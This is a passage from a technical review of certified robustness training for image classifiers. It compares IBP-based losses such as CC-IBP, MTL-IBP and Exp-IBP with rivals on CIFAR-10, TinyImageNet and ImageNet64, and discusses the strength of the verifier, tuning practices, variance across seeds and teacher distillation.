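| Closest fit to the branch-and-bound loss | 81.93% | 61.12% |
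| Lowest combined validation loss | 79.95% | 63.70% |

The closest fit lowers verified accuracy by 2.58 points and raises standard accuracy by 1.98 points, so someone who cares more about unperturbed images could still prefer it. But a close approximation was supposed to produce robust networks, and its verified accuracy is clearly lower.

Using the branch-and-bound loss as a stand-in for the true worst-case loss leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. Where branch-and-bound ran out of time, its loss may be well above the true worst case, and a training loss that fits it closely may not fit the true worst case. A different α could therefore give the closest fit to the true worst-case loss.

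The α that best approximates the worst-case loss need not be the best one for training, plausibly because that loss measures only whether a network is robust. Training also has to make robustness easier to prove, as the attack-trained networks in the first section showed. Putting more weight on the IBP bounds does this, even when it pushes the loss above the worst case.

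## Benchmark results and independent re-tests

In their 2024 paper, De Palma and colleagues compared CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP with the best results earlier papers had reported for other methods, on any architecture. They used CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets of 64 × 64 colour images: TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, and ImageNet64, a lower-resolution version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The table compares one of their losses with a leading competing method of the time, listing standard accuracy before verified accuracy.

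| Benchmark | Expressive loss | Accuracy | Rival | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 80.09% / 63.78% | STAPS | 79.76% / 62.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | SortNet | 54.84% / 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 38.61% / 26.39% | STAPS | 28.98% / 22.16% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Exp-IBP | 22.73% / 13.30% | SortNet | 14.79% / 9.54% |

STAPS, from 2023, extends SABR by using IBP for the first layers of the network and an attack for the rest. SortNet, from 2022, uses an architecture whose outputs cannot change by more than its inputs do.

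The lead at 2/255 is small. SABR on a network twice as wide had already reached 79.89% and 63.28%, so CC-IBP improved verified accuracy by half a point. CC-IBP trained much faster than STAPS, in about 5 hours compared with 39, though on different hardware. At 8/255, SortNet was better on both measures, and MTL-IBP's verified accuracy was only half a point higher than that of the best IBP-trained network. The large gains were on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64.

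Exp-IBP's lead on ImageNet64 over CC-IBP (11.87% verified accuracy) and MTL-IBP (12.13%) may be partly due to slow verification, which led De Palma and colleagues to run branch-and-bound only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05. This limit favoured Exp-IBP because its loss is lower than MTL-IBP's at the same α. They suspected that smaller values of α would work better. In 2026, De Palma trained CC-IBP with α = 0.005 and a wider penultimate layer, and standard accuracy rose from 19.62% to 26.41% and verified accuracy from 11.87% to 13.56%.

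### How much depends on the verifier

De Palma and colleagues also checked the same networks with cheaper verifiers. CROWN, in the middle column, computes linear bounds without any splitting. These are the verified accuracies of the CC-IBP networks:

| Benchmark | IBP | Better of CROWN and IBP | Branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
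| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.92% | 10.64% | 11.87% |

The network for perturbation radius 2/255 was trained with very little weight on the interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds, and IBP cannot prove it robust on any test image. The network for 8/255 was trained with half the weight on those bounds, and IBP can prove it robust on nearly as many test images as branch-and-bound can.

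The ranking of training methods can reverse when the verifier is weak. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with the settings from the original papers and verified them with CROWN alone. The IBP-trained network had a verified accuracy of 53.21%, compared with 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. Someone who lacks the compute for branch-and-bound would therefore gain no verified accuracy by using these MTL-IBP settings instead of IBP, although standard accuracy would be almost 13 points higher.

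On TinyImageNet, networks trained with each of the three losses in the 2024 paper had at least 22.96% of images verified without splitting, more than STAPS's 22.16%, so the gains on this dataset do not depend on splitting.

### Two objections about tuning

De Palma and colleagues disclosed that they tuned their settings on the evaluation images, as is usual in the field. This inflates results, because the best-scoring of many settings will partly suit those particular images.

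One reply comes from their CIFAR-10 study of the worst-case loss, where they chose α on held-out images. The table sets the test results for the α with the lowest combined validation loss beside the original ones:

| ε | Loss | Tuned on test images | α chosen on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 80.09% / 63.78% | 79.95% / 63.70% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.26% / 63.33% |
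| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 53.71% / 35.27% | 53.62% / 35.11% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 57.15% / 33.84% |

CC-IBP's results barely changed, while MTL-IBP at 8/255 gained nearly four points of standard accuracy and lost 1.6 points of verified accuracy. This only partly answers the concern about tuning on test images, because the other settings, such as the strength of the L1 penalty, still came from runs tuned that way. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their whole search on held-out images, every method did worse at 2/255 than it had with tuning on the test set. They concluded that published figures substantially overstate how well these networks generalise.

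The other objection is that the older methods were poorly tuned. SABR's published results on TinyImageNet were 28.85% standard and 20.46% verified accuracy, far below CC-IBP's. De Palma and colleagues retuned SABR on the same architecture, shrinking the box from 0.4 to 0.01 of the radius and making the L1 penalty 50 times stronger. It then reached 38.68% standard and 25.85% verified accuracy, closing about nine tenths of the gap in verified accuracy.

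De Palma and colleagues read SABR's improvement as support for their hypothesis, because SABR is expressive and should match the other expressive losses when tuned properly. But SABR was just as expressive when it scored 20.46%, and the new L1 penalty may account for part of the improvement. Most importantly, SABR was the only rival they retuned on this dataset. Showing that expressive losses have an advantage would also require retuning the methods that are not expressive.

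### Equal tuning for every method

For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained every method on the same seven-layer network, searched systematically for good settings, and used the same verifier and time limit. They also corrected errors in batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using statistics from the current batch of images. Some published code changed these statistics partway through a training step.

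| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

MTL-IBP has the highest verified accuracy on all three benchmarks, but its lead over IBP is more than eight points at 2/255 and only 0.13 points, or 13 images out of 10,000, at 8/255. Its standard accuracy at 8/255 is still nearly six points higher than IBP's. A better verifier could raise MTL-IBP's verified accuracy at that radius only slightly, because attacks succeed against the network on all but 36.02% of the images.

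The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified-training methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.3. There were 452 images, out of 10,000 in the test set, on which none of the six networks was verifiably robust. If the networks' failures were independent, there would be almost no such images. Some inputs seem to be hard for all current methods, which may be why changing the loss makes little difference at large radii.

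Equal treatment did not guarantee good settings for every method. SABR's 20.96% on TinyImageNet is almost five points below what De Palma and colleagues had already obtained with it, so part of MTL-IBP's lead on TinyImageNet comes from the search for settings.

### Whole trade-off curves

Kaulen and colleagues objected to judging each method by a single network, since a method can look better simply because its inventors preferred verified accuracy to standard accuracy, or the reverse. They instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

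Their search used Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model of past trials suggests the next settings to try. Each method had three runs of 100 trials on each benchmark. To save time, the search scored networks with incomplete verifiers, and only selected networks from the resulting front went on to α,β-CROWN. The table gives one point from each front:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
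|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 81.96% / 64.11% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method, tightens the IBP bounds with linear ones at the output. Its verified accuracy at 2/255 was 7.3 points below MTL-IBP's in CTBENCH and 3.6 points below in the tests by Kaulen and colleagues. The older methods improved partly because Kaulen and colleagues let them mix in the loss on unperturbed images, which later papers had dropped as unnecessary.

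Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent advances are smaller than the literature suggests. This is clearest at 8/255, where every method has networks on the combined front and the differences are modest. At the small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP have networks on the front, and their advantage in standard accuracy is larger than earlier papers reported. SABR generally does better where standard accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP where verified accuracy is high. On TinyImageNet, the SABR network in the table has 2.4 points higher standard accuracy than the MTL-IBP network but 3.3 points lower verified accuracy.

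On CIFAR-10, neither of the other two losses from the 2024 paper clearly outperformed MTL-IBP. At 2/255, CC-IBP performed about as well as MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP slightly worse. At 8/255, both were marginally worse.

These fronts come from tuning on the test images, so the absolute numbers are probably too high. The fronts depend little on verification time, though. Cutting the verification limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left them unchanged, and for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

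### Variation between training runs

Two networks trained with identical settings still differ, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. De Palma and colleagues trained CC-IBP at 8/255 three more times. Verified accuracy ranged from 34.73% to 35.34%, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. The 0.13-point difference between MTL-IBP and IBP in CTBENCH is well within that variation.

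In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, and tried to verify each on 100 images. At a radius of 0.007, the average verified accuracy was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. This standard deviation is larger than the improvement reported in any of the eleven papers they surveyed, including those that introduced COLT and SABR. None of the eleven reported confidence intervals.

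Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to keep a verifier's bounds tight, so it is unsurprising that verifiability varied by chance. Certified training is far more stable. Over six runs of CC-IBP at 2/255, De Palma found an average verified accuracy of 63.51%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.25 points. Random seeds could explain many of the differences of a few tenths of a point in this literature, but not the eight-point gap between MTL-IBP and IBP at 2/255.

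### Does the loss have to be expressive?

Several expressive losses perform about equally well after careful tuning, so the exact formula seems to matter little. Whether a method needs to be expressive depends on the benchmark.

In the most direct test, De Palma and colleagues replaced the attack point in CC-IBP with the unperturbed image. The resulting loss, like the original IBP mixture from 2018, is not expressive. At 2/255, verified accuracy fell from 62.94% to 38.80%, even though they had raised α to make verification easier. Kaulen and colleagues' tuned IBP runs, which combine the same two components, reach about 56%. Their results suggest that a thorough search for better weights would not have closed the gap. At 8/255, the same replacement lowered verified accuracy by only two points and raised standard accuracy by four.

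Some methods that are not expressive get results close to those of expressive losses. IBP-R cannot be reduced to IBP training, yet it averaged 41.10% standard and 25.95% verified accuracy on TinyImageNet when De Palma retuned it. CC-IBP averaged 41.31% and 26.45%, and the confidence intervals overlap. STAPS always uses an attack in its last layers, so enlarging its box does not produce the IBP loss either, but in CTBENCH it was within 0.2 points of MTL-IBP at 2/255.

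Expressivity is therefore not necessary for a good result on a single benchmark, and SABR's first result on TinyImageNet shows that it is not sufficient without good settings. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that an expressive loss can adapt to every benchmark. The alternatives for standard ReLU networks each have a clear weakness: IBP-R at 8/255, IBP at 2/255, and STAPS on TinyImageNet, at least with the settings tried so far.

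### Later uses and the best results so far

In 2026, De Palma used attack-trained networks as teachers, to draw on their higher accuracy. A student network trains with CC-IBP and also learns to imitate the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer. For each feature j, let t_j be the teacher's value on the unperturbed image and s_j the student's value at the attack point. The method mixes s_j with the student's IBP limits l_j and u_j, using the same α as the loss:

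a_j = (1 − α) · s_j + α · l_j

b_j = (1 − α) · s_j + α · u_j

It then adds a penalty proportional to

Σ max{(a_j − t_j)², (b_j − t_j)²}

The penalty pulls the student towards the teacher's features while keeping its own intervals narrow. Averages over six runs were:

| Benchmark | CC-IBP | CC-IBP with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
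| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

Only the gain in verified accuracy at 8/255 is too small to distinguish from chance. The students were easier to verify than their teachers. On the first 500 test images at 2/255, one teacher had a verified accuracy of 1.2% and its student had 64.4%.

Expressive losses can also improve robustness to attacks when no proof of robustness is needed. Training on single-step attacks sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists those attacks but loses almost all its accuracy under stronger ones. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that Exp-IBP can prevent this if α is tuned to do so. In some settings, Exp-IBP with single-step attacks matched or beat training with five-step attacks.

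The highest verified accuracies in all these comparisons are:

| Benchmark | Verified | Standard | Method and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.54% | 79.87% | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ReLU networks | 35.44% | 53.35% | MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, any architecture | 40.39% | 54.84% | SortNet, quoted by De Palma and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.67% | 39.75% | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues |
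| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.12% | 28.62% | CC-IBP with teacher, De Palma |

All the ReLU-network results use settings tuned on the evaluation images. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the highest certified accuracy comes from a single selected network. CC-IBP with a teacher averages only 0.11 points less and has 1.7 points more standard accuracy.
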